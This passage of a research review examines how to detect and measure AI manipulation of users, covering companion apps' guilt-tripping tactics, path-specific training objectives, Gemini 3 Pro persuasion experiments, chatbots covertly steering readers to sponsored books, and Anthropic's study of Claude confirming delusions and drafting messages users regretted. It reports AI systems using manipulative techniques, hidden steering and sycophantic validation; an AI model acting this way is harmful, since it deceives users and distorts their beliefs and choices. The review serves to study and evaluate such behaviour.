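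The audit is weaker evidence about why the apps behave this way. A company might have written the tactic into the character's instructions, or its training might have rewarded longer chats. The model might also be imitating clingy lovers from fiction in its training data. De Freitas and colleagues suspected that companies might build in such tactics because the tactics are profitable, but an audit of replies can't distinguish these explanations. Now that the audit is public, a company that keeps the tactic can hardly say it didn't know, so its position is like that of the Instagram engineer after March.

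The companies may also have a reason to stop. In a final experiment, the tactics made people more likely to say that the app was manipulative and that they would leave it and criticise it to others. Needy or coercive messages had the strongest effect. A company that measures only minutes of use would see the increase at once but might not connect the tactics with users who leave months later.

### Removing the reward for changing people

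Designers can prevent such incentives by not rewarding a system for anything it gains by changing the user. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use the term "delicate" state for the part of the world that an agent shouldn't use in this way, such as a person's political beliefs. Designers can't easily say which beliefs are best, and an agent that sets out to change them can do a lot of harm.

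An agent normally chooses the action a with the highest expected reward, which includes any reward it gets by changing the delicate state Z:

ordinary score of a = E[U(a, Z as it would be after a)]

A path-specific objective replaces that last part with the delicate state under some harmless default action, such as doing nothing:

path-specific score of a = E[U(a, Z as it would be after the default)]

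U is the total reward, and E is the average over possible outcomes. In a chart of causes and effects, the designers have cut the path that runs from the agent's action through the person's beliefs to the reward. The agent still gets credit for effects that reach its reward by other routes.

Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. The path-specific objective scores every action as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent does take the short path, but it has no reason to cause the fall.

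A path-specific agent is close to one that doesn't intend to change people, since Farquhar and colleagues base their idea of intention on incentives. It also differs from an agent told to keep people as they are, which may interfere with someone who is changing for her own reasons. A path-specific agent gains nothing by changing her or by holding her back.

This approach is harder to apply to a chatbot. When a chatbot warns a customer that the red shoes fall apart, the warning helps her only by changing her beliefs. If the designers treat her beliefs about the shoes as delicate, the chatbot earns no reward for the warning. They would have to let it earn reward by informing her but not by changing her tastes or making her anxious, and real messages often do several of these at once.

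Choosing what to treat as delicate is just as awkward for Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot. Its patients were already gullible. An objective that treats only their gullibility as delicate removes any incentive to increase it, but still lets the chatbot exploit it for higher ratings. If the designers also treat a patient's pleasure at each reply as delicate, the chatbot may no longer learn much from the ratings about which replies are good.

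Beyond a single step, designers generally can't work out from experiments alone what would have happened to the delicate state under the default action. They also need a simulation or further assumptions, and a simulation of a person's beliefs may be badly wrong.

Even a perfect version of the path-specific objective would leave some harm in place. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender that earned a point for each click. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. With the path-specific objective, users' tastes drifted more slowly than with ordinary training, and the recommendations were about as accurate. But tastes drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

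Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if people are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning unlikely to be harmed by influence that isn't aimed at them. They give the example of a user who is most interested in articles that would also radicalise him. A recommender that gets no reward for changing his views may still show him those articles because he likes them now. He could then become an extremist without there being any intention or training incentive to change him.

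## What controlled experiments can detect

A recommender can radicalise someone without aiming to, so knowing how a company trained an agent isn't enough to know how it affects people. Researchers can measure the effect more directly by deciding at random who talks to the agent and who doesn't. If the two groups then choose differently, the agent is probably the reason.

Controlled experiments on manipulation are expensive because they need hundreds or thousands of people. Reading an agent's conversations before release and counting the guilt trips and false deadlines would be cheaper, but the counts would predict how much the agent changes people's choices only if the techniques a reader can see are the ones that work.

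### Nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies in which Google DeepMind tested its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for instance on whether they supported a policy or which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers then assigned about a third of them to each of three conditions:

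- Static cards: participants turned over cards with written arguments.
- Covert goal: they exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had instructions to win them over to one side. It also had instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
- Explicit steering: they chatted with Gemini in the same way, but its instructions also told it to use specific manipulative techniques.

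The cards were also one-sided. In the health studies, they carried three favourable reviews of one supplement and three critical reviews of its rival. The comparison therefore measures what a persuasive chatbot adds to one-sided written material, and provides little evidence about its effect on people who would otherwise have decided on their own.

Akbulut and colleagues measured changes in belief in two ways. A belief counted as strengthened if a participant who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. It counted as flipped if a participant who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint.

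The researchers also asked participants to commit money. In the policy studies, participants could donate part of a bonus (£3 in the UK) to a civic group that shared their final view. In the finance studies, they split an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and could then stake a real £1 bonus on their split, with a chance of doubling it or losing half. In the health studies, they could give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Each study also asked for a commitment that cost nothing, such as signing a petition or agreeing to see an adviser. The researchers had invented the civic groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

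The percentages below come from the study's participant counts. The numbers in brackets are odds ratios, which divide the odds in each chatbot condition by the odds with the cards. For example, the odds that a participant flipped to the other fund were 327 to 175 with explicit steering and 153 to 282 with the cards, so the odds ratio is 3.44.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Explicit steering |
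|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
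| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

Gemini had by far the largest effect in finance, and it changed people's beliefs more than what they did with their money. Finance was the only subject in which the money measure differed by more than chance would readily explain. Even there, staking the bonus may partly reflect how confident people had become in their own split.

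On health, Gemini strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did when it was given only a covert goal. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on this topic, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The health cards were also unusually convincing, perhaps because people trusted what looked like reviews from a focus group, so the cards account for some of the difference between topics.

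The odds ratios combine all three countries, which differed on every measure in every subject. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. On policy and health, Indians were more likely to commit money and to sign up for something free, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. On policy, Americans were more likely than Britons to donate and to strengthen their beliefs. But these comparisons pool participants who chatted with Gemini and participants who read cards, so they may show that Indians give more readily to civic groups rather than that Gemini has more influence over them.

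### Whether the visible techniques change people's choices

In the policy studies, another language model searched all of Gemini's replies for eight techniques: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, making people doubt their own perception, and making them doubt the people and institutions around them. Akbulut and colleagues call the share of replies with at least one of these techniques the model's propensity, and the resulting change in people its efficacy. Propensity was 30.3% with explicit steering and 8.8% with the covert goal alone.

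Explicit steering did not work much better than the covert goal, as it should have if these techniques were what changed people's minds. On policy, it flipped 49% of opposed participants, compared with 46% for the covert goal, and none of the four policy measures differed significantly between the two groups. The groups also donated equally often. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative techniques does not consistently predict how well it influences people.

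Participants were less likely to move towards Gemini's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned others or cast doubt on the participants' surroundings. This doesn't prove that fear backfires, because Gemini may have used it when someone was already resisting.

The techniques could still matter more than these results suggest. Only about 500 people in each chatbot condition started out opposed to Gemini's side, so the 3-percentage-point difference in flipped beliefs has a margin of error of about 6 points. Explicit steering could have raised the share who flipped by as much as 9 points, or not raised it. People in the covert-goal group also encountered some of the techniques. If each reply had an independent 8.8% chance of containing one, 37% of five-reply conversations would include at least one, compared with 84% at the explicit-steering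 group's higher rate.

Counting the techniques is also difficult. The AI judge correctly classified 95% of the clear examples that experts had labelled, but it agreed with human labellers on only 57% of a harder set. If many labels are wrong, even an effective technique will seem only weakly related to people's choices. The researchers counted techniques only in the policy conversations, where they had validated the judge. In the health conversations, explicit steering flipped 55% of opposed participants and the covert goal flipped 41%, so the extra instructions did make a difference there.

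Techniques and outcomes were more closely related in the eBook experiment by Salvi and colleagues. They checked the chatbots' descriptions for eleven persuasive strategies and compared sponsored books with the others. The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book in superlatives, so praise couldn't explain why people chose a sponsored book in some conversations and not in others. Caveats and warnings in the descriptions of the other books were the best predictor that a person would choose a sponsored one. The next best predictor was brief, flat descriptions of the other books.

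The researchers told the chatbots in another group to hide that they were trying to persuade readers. These chatbots used most of the strategies less, and the share of readers who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. Differences in strategy statistically account for 57% of that fall. But the chatbots chose their own strategies, so something about certain readers may have led both the chatbots to add caveats and the readers to choose sponsored books.

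The eight techniques that Akbulut and colleagues counted don't include a dull description of a rival book, and a reader would notice the problem only by comparing that description with the chatbot's description of the sponsored book. Li ran into a similar problem with an AI judge that read 20 conversations in which the questioning program had left out a rival product's strength. The judge rated every final recommendation as consistent with what the shopper had said, although five shoppers ended up with a clearly worse product than they could have had. When Li asked whether the conversation had covered the main trade-off between the products, the judge answered no in all 20.

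A test based only on transcripts can establish that an agent lied or exploited someone's guilt, and anyone who judges manipulation by its process can object on that basis alone. But it is a poor measure of how much an agent changes people, and it can easily miss steering that isn't visible in any single sentence.

### Strong influence that may be persuasion

Measuring efficacy has a different weakness, because people also change their minds for good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it covers both persuasion and manipulation. They suggest Gemini may have done so well in finance because people could engage with technical details in a conversation more than they could on static cards. The measure doesn't distinguish a woman who moved her money because she came to understand the risk from one who moved it because Gemini frightened her.

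Information alone may be enough to influence people very strongly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text chat, without being told whether their partner was human. On a scale of 0 to 100, AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

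In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had chatted with professional fundraisers gave about 7p more than people who had chatted about something non-political, and those who had chatted with an AI gave about 21p more.

These effects don't show that the AI manipulated anyone. In the policy experiments, the researchers told it to persuade people with information, and its advantage seems to have come from how much it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. If those debaters weren't manipulating people, the AI could probably have matched them without manipulation too.

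But giving people more information isn't always harmless. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may persuade people a little, that a long list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or that people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The experiments can't distinguish people who responded to reasons by weighing each claim, even if some were false, from people who were impressed only by the length of the list. They also don't show whether the donors were glad to have given.

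### Giving people different goals

Turner's definition of obstruction suggests an experiment in which researchers would give people different goals, keep the agent the same, and measure how well people do with and without the agent. The researchers wouldn't need to list manipulative techniques or treat all influence as suspect.

For example, experimenters could promise each shopper £5 for coming home with shoes of a certain colour, and choose red, blue or green at random. Half of the shoppers would use the agent and half would shop alone. For each goal P, the average earnings with and without the agent estimate V(P, on) and V(P, off). If shoppers with the agent earn less for any colour, the agent obstructs that goal.

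Checking every goal separately requires many more participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 70% to 60%, experimenters would need about 350 shoppers with the agent and 350 without it for each goal, or about 2,100 people for three goals and 7,000 for ten. Checking more goals also makes it more likely that the success rate for one of them will look worse by chance.

Paying people to want red shoes also limits what the test can detect. An agent can't easily persuade a shopper to stop wanting £5, so the test would catch agents that lie to or confuse shoppers but not agents that change what shoppers want. Researchers could instead ask shoppers to rank the colours a week earlier and treat that ranking as their goal. But then it would count as a failure if an honest adviser persuaded a shopper to prefer blue, so the researchers would have to decide which changes of mind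 are losses.

Li's simulation comes close to this design. For each type of product, Li created simulated shoppers with five fixed combinations of preferences and budget, and made each of two products the sponsored one in turn. Compared with a neutral question, the question that left out the rival's strength left shoppers worse off in 12 of 40 cases and better off in none. Shoppers lost nothing in the 16 cases where the sponsored product was the best one, and lost an average of 0.091 in the other 24, on a scale where the headphones scored between about 0.5 and 0.8.

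When Li replaced the program that made the final choice with a simple statistical rule, the average loss was almost the same, so that program didn't cause the loss. But Li compared one agent with another, not with having no agent. A real shopper who chooses badly on her own might do better with the agent, even if its questions are biased, and then it wouldn't be obstructing her by Turner's definition.

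Simulated shoppers cost little, and the researcher knows exactly what they want, but an agent may treat them differently from real people. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced real participants with simulated ones, the share of Gemini's replies that used a manipulative technique rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering and from 8.8% to 22.3% with a covert goal. They think this is probably because real and simulated people converse differently.

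With real people, it is often easier to vary what the agent promotes than what people want. Salvi and colleagues did this with their randomly sponsored books, and readers who ignored sponsorship would have picked one about 20% of the time. Suppose that a share f of readers take whatever the chatbot promotes and the rest choose as if nothing were sponsored. For the persuasive chatbot,

0.612 = f + 0.2(1 − f)

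which gives f = 0.515. On this simple model, the sponsor made the choice for about half of the readers. The same calculation gives 3% for the ordinary search page and 26% for the chatbot that hid its persuasion.

In another group, readers got a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label. They still chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, which makes f about 44%, and the difference from the unlabelled chatbot could be due to chance. Asking people whether an agent has steered them doesn't help much either, since only 22% of readers who faced the unlabelled persuasive chatbot reported any bias.

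This is strong evidence of steering but not of obstruction, because nobody measured how well the books suited their readers. Readers who used a chatbot were no more confident that their book was a good fit than those who used the search page, so there is no sign that the chatbots led them to better or worse choices.

The finance studies of Gemini could be adapted to measure a loss. Every participant had the same goal, to make as much profit as possible over five years. Researchers could instead tell some participants that they will need the money for a house next year and others that they are saving for retirement. An agent that recommended the risky fund to everyone would then probably obstruct the first group and serve the second.

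### Telling people what happened and letting them choose again

A test of endorsement would begin after people had made their choice. Researchers would tell them the agent's instructions and show them the messages in which it had followed those instructions. After a week, people could choose again from all the options, without the agent and at no cost.

Some people would change their minds in a week anyway, and others would because any disclosure makes them uneasy. The researchers would therefore need to run the same steps with a neutral agent and leave some users of each agent uninformed. Suppose that 30% of steered shoppers switch if they learn about the steering and 12% switch if they don't. With the neutral agent, the figures are 15% and 10%. Disclosure then adds 18 percentage points among the steered shoppers and 5 among the others, so about 13 points are due to learning about the steering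 itself.

None of the experiments described here included all of these steps. Salvi and colleagues came closest when they repeated their dollar offer after revealing the sponsored books, but they did so immediately, and readers couldn't pick a different book. Between 30% and 39% of each group had kept their book at the first offer. In the persuasion groups, that share fell by about 5 points at the second offer, equivalent to between one in eight and one in six of the readers who had kept their book.

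Persuasion may explain only part of that fall. The share who kept their book also fell by 3.2 points among readers whose chatbot had listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, so the two groups differed by only about 2 points. The share fell by 5 points even among readers who had seen the labels all along. The researchers had by then described the experiment as a study of manipulation, which may have put some people off a book they would otherwise have enjoyed.

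In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people from the policy experiments to rate the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. People may have thought the arguments over and rejected them, or they may have forgotten them. The researchers can't tell which, because the survey only repeated the original questions. If they had first shown half of these people which of the AI's claims were false, they could have learned whether the remaining effect depended on those claims.

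Akbulut and colleagues explained their deception to participants in a video followed by a compulsory quiz, but only after taking all their measurements. They could have asked participants to divide their money between the two funds again after the quiz.

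## What records of real conversations can detect

Unlike experiments, in which researchers choose the topics, a company's records contain conversations that people began for their own reasons, about their own marriages and jobs. Some of these people return to tell the chatbot how its advice turned out, so the records may show whether people notice influence that led them away from their values, and whether they reject it. But the records include no comparison group, and nobody tells the users how the AI tried to influence them, which researchers can do after an experiment.

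In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic, with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude.

### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

The study calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her values, or her actions don't fit her values. A conversation disempowers her if it moves her in any of these directions.

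Suppose a man is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI might distort his beliefs by leading him to think the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or he might know and care about the forest, but the conversation distorts his value judgment by pressing him, without his noticing, into the view that economic needs come first. In a third case, his beliefs and values aren't distorted, but he is short of time and asks the AI to write his public comment. If the comment doesn't express his position, his action is out of line with his values, even if the AI simply made a mistake.

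This definition concerns what happens to a person, whereas Turner's concerns what she is able to do. The man could have written his own comment, but he still counts as disempowered. Losing a skill doesn't count unless the person needs it to see accurately, judge for herself or act on her values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

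A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands her illness. The doctor could lead the patient away from what she wants, but whether that happens depends on what the doctor does.

### How an AI rated the conversations

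The sample consisted of conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those that were clearly technical or factual, or in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of the three kinds of distortion in every remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four things that might make distortion more likely: the user's treatment of the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability.

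The belief rating depends mainly on what the AI says, and ranges from mild when it lets a minor error pass to severe when it confirms a delusion. The ratings for value judgments and actions depend more on how much the user lets the AI decide. The rating for value judgments is severe only if the user systematically lets the AI decide what is right, and the rating for actions is severe only if the user leaves many decisions to it in several parts of life.

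For privacy reasons, nobody read the 1.5 million conversations. To check the AI's ratings, one person rated 50 other conversations, which users had submitted as feedback, on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a loose test, because a rater that always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation except those rated "severe". In a separate test, Haiku discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

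Even a small error rate matters a lot when counting something rare. Opus found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. If it had wrongly given that rating to 1% of the conversations that passed the first filter, it would have produced about 1,100 false alarms. A check on 50 conversations is too small to rule this out. Opus may also have missed real cases, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The researchers warn against reading their figures as precise.

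### How often it happened

The rates below are shares of all 1.5 million conversations. The middle row is based on counts of the conversations that the researchers grouped for closer study. The severe rate for actions, 1 in 6,000, comes from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*.

| | Beliefs | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential | 0.076% | Between the other two | About 0.017% |
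| Moderate or severe potential | About 0.48% | About 0.53% | About 0.88% |
| Signs of actual distortion | 0.048% | None found | 0.018% |

Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential for distorted beliefs. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily.

Severe vulnerability, meaning that the user was in an acute crisis or had a severely reduced capacity to decide, was more common, at about one conversation in 300. It describes the user's condition rather than an effect of the AI. But the potential for distortion was generally higher when users were more vulnerable, or more attached to, dependent on or deferential to the AI. Where that potential was at least moderate, signs of actual distortion were also more common among these users, especially those who were attached to the AI or treated it as an authority.

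The subject of the conversation made a large difference. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with about 5% on society and culture, about 5% on health, and less than 1% on software development. Software made up about 40% of all use, which lowered the overall rate. The same model could have a much higher overall rate at a company whose users mostly discuss their relationships.

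In a post about the study, Anthropic wrote that AI's influence on people's personal lives is helpful in the vast majority of cases. That may be true, but the study didn't measure benefit, so a conversation that wasn't flagged for possible harm didn't necessarily help.

### What people regretted

Some users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. A summary of about 50 such cases includes phrases like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some of the messages led to arguments, and some recipients blocked the sender.

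A summary of about 50 cases of distorted belief describes people who became convinced that the police were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of these beliefs. Most of them said they still believed and expressed no regret.

The rating rules partly explain why people seem to notice when an AI has led them to act badly but not when it has led them to believe something false. Opus counted an action as distorted only if the user regretted it, resented it or recognised that it didn't reflect his own judgment or values. It could count a belief as distorted if the user was convinced of something false or had acted on it, even if he had no regrets. A real difference is also plausible, since a man whose girlfriend blocks him over a message he sent learns within an hour that it was a mistake, whereas someone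 who thinks the police are watching him can treat every parked car as further evidence.

The study can't measure what share of people regret sending AI-written messages, because it leaves out everyone who was happy with the message or regretted it silently. The rules for actions also cover people who regretted relying on Claude at all, even if they never sent anything.

Opus also had to judge whether each belief was false. That's easy if a man thinks his dead uncle is following him, but much harder if a woman decides that her husband is hiding money, because the transcript doesn't show his bank account.

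Opus also wrote the descriptions that these summaries are based on, and the phrases in them are illustrative, not verbatim. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that summaries from the same analysis tool are sometimes uncharitable, for example describing a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence". Anthropic originally tested the accuracy of the tool's descriptions of what people talked about, not its judgments of how the AI behaved or how users felt. The appendix recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, which Sharma and colleagues did for their main rates. The warning applies more to details such as the finding that most believers kept believing.

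*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analyses 100,000 public conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, looking for errors that users don't notice. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) defines one such failure, the "Confidence Trap", in which the AI states something false with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it. The conversation looks successful, but an outsider can find the error by checking the facts, whereas nobody can look up whether a value is really the user's own.

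### Why finding no distorted values shows so little

Opus found no case in which a user's value judgments had actually been distorted. A case counted only if the user adopted a value because of the AI and then, in the same conversation, disowned it or expressed regret or discomfort about it.

A woman might keep asking an AI whether her sister treats her fairly. It tells her that her sister is selfish and that she owes her sister nothing, and over time she comes to think that family loyalty is foolish. The study doesn't count her if she goes on thinking so. Even if she changes her mind a year later, it counts her only if she reopens the old conversation to say so and the researchers happen to sample it.

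This could easily produce a count of zero. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 150 of the 1.5 million conversations changed someone's values in a way they would reject on reflection. If 10% of these people noticed, and 5% of those returned to the same conversation to complain, the researchers should expect to find 150 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.75 cases. They would have nearly an even chance of finding none, even if Opus never missed a complaint.

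We also don't know whether Opus would have recognised a case of distorted values. The researchers refined its rules for beliefs and actions on a handful of real examples, but they couldn't find one for values. Yet they report an approval rate for conversations with distorted values in a separate analysis of user feedback, so Opus must have flagged some there. Sharma and colleagues say that finding no cases in the main sample is not evidence that none exist, and they compare such changes to losing oneself in a relationship and realising it only years later.

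### What a thumbs-up measures

The feedback analysis covered 563,612 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, and about 80% got a thumbs-up. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of distortion. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. The rate was well below average only where users' actions or values had actually been distorted, which is unsurprising because those users had often just said they were unhappy.

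The analysis covered each conversation only up to the rated message. A man may give a thumbs-up to a draft of a message to his wife before he sends it, when he can't yet know the result or regret it. His click is a kind of approval, but it probably comes before much reflection. The data also don't show how he would have rated a different draft.

Such ratings can affect training. Companies often train chatbots with a preference model, which scores possible answers by how much people would like them. To test which answers such a model scores highly, the researchers had Opus write 3,600 conversations in which a user seeks validation or asks to be told what to do. They kept the 360 that most readily drew disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then used a preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups of these answers.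 If the model tended to give disempowering answers higher scores, they should have become more common among the selected answers as the groups grew.

The share of disempowering answers hardly changed. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It didn't discourage disempowering ones, but it seems not to have favoured them either, although users apparently preferred them.

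The examples raise a doubt about what the experiment measured. In one, a divorcing father says that his daughter has screamed at him and is crying in her room, and asks what to do tonight. Both answers tell him to comfort her and not to punish her that night. One also says that he knows his daughter better than the AI does and asks what feels truer to him. The researchers' AI grader classed only the answer without this addition as disempowering, and the preference model scored that more directive answer higher, 1.85 to 1.23. The researchers admit that their grader sometimes graded identical advice differently only because one answer included a phrase such as "you know best". An AI could add such a phrase to manipulative advice too.

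### The rise during 2025

The same feedback covers October 2024 to November 2025. Over that time, the share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion grew, most sharply after May 2025. The share with signs of actually distorted beliefs rose to about 1% by August and then partly declined.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the time the increase began. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to these models, partly because it built up over months rather than jumping when they were released. People were also discussing riskier subjects more often, though the rate rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started giving feedback.

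Better models could raise the rate of potential distortion without distorting anyone's beliefs. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 rated conversations have a potential for distortion and 300 are complaints about broken code. If a new model prevents 200 of those complaints, 800 conversations remain, including the same 20, and the rate rises from 2% to 2.5%.

Researchers can reduce this problem by giving different models the same material. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 on prepared opening prompts. ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions about a third as strongly as ChatGPT-4o and escalated them about a sixth as strongly, although the two behaved much more alike in open-ended intellectual discussions. *DelusionEval* (2026) compares models on excerpts from 18 people's conversations. GPT-4o scored 18.4 points higher than the older GPT-4 Turbo on its measure of delusional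 behaviour, and leaving out any one person changed this gap only slightly. A newer model can be better or worse than its predecessor. These comparisons concern OpenAI's models, so they don't explain the rise in Claude's feedback.

### Delegation is not manipulation

Suppose a man hates writing and asks Claude to write every message he sends to a woman he is dating. He knows what he wants to say, likes the drafts and sends them unchanged. The study's rules would probably give this at least a moderate rating for actions, because he has handed over a personal matter. But he chose to delegate, and the AI hasn't steered him. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference isn't a problem in itself. Their potential rate for actions therefore comes closer to measuring how often people hand over personal decisions than how often an AI manipulates them.

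Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies of Claude's records that Anthropic let outside researchers design. A Stanford University group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of about 250,000 conversations. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted, and people usually adapted what Claude wrote. This is some reassurance that people are in charge, though someone who sets the direction may have got the idea from an earlier conversation.

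The belief ratings come closer to measuring manipulation. Most often, a user looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it. Claude rarely made things up. If Claude agreed because agreement pleases people, whether or not they had reason to believe the claim, Klenk would probably call that manipulative. The users were still active participants, and many arrived with the belief already half formed.

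The ratings would miss some manipulation. Li's headphone conversation contains no false claim or moral verdict, and nobody hands over an important decision, so Opus would probably have rated it "none" on all three scales.

### Following people for longer

Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a user's views changed over months. Anthropic's tool isn't designed to follow people over time. Each study draws its own random sample, and Anthropic says it would have to reconsider the privacy risks if it supported such research.

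*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an in-depth study of 51 daily chatbot users, describes realistic evidence about cumulative use as scarce. According to *Who's in Charge?*, two randomised trials of sustained use, by Luettgau and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues, found no clear long-term benefit to well-being. This doesn't show that the AI manipulated anyone, because people can follow sound advice that they fully endorse and be no happier for it.

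Teaching people to notice distortion might help before such evidence arrives. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) matches the aims of an existing teaching framework to the problems that Sharma and colleagues describe. The aims fit distorted beliefs, values and actions well, but fit attachment and dependence less well. The paper acknowledges that this matching was done after reading Sharma and colleagues' work, and a good match doesn't show that the teaching would help students resist an AI.

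Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, randomised trials and analysis of several conversations with the same person. Researchers could also adapt the disclosure test for experiments to real conversations by showing willing users their old chats a few months later and asking what they still stood by. They would also need to reach people who had stopped using the chatbot, because someone who quit after the chatbot damaged her marriage may never have gone back to tell it what happened.
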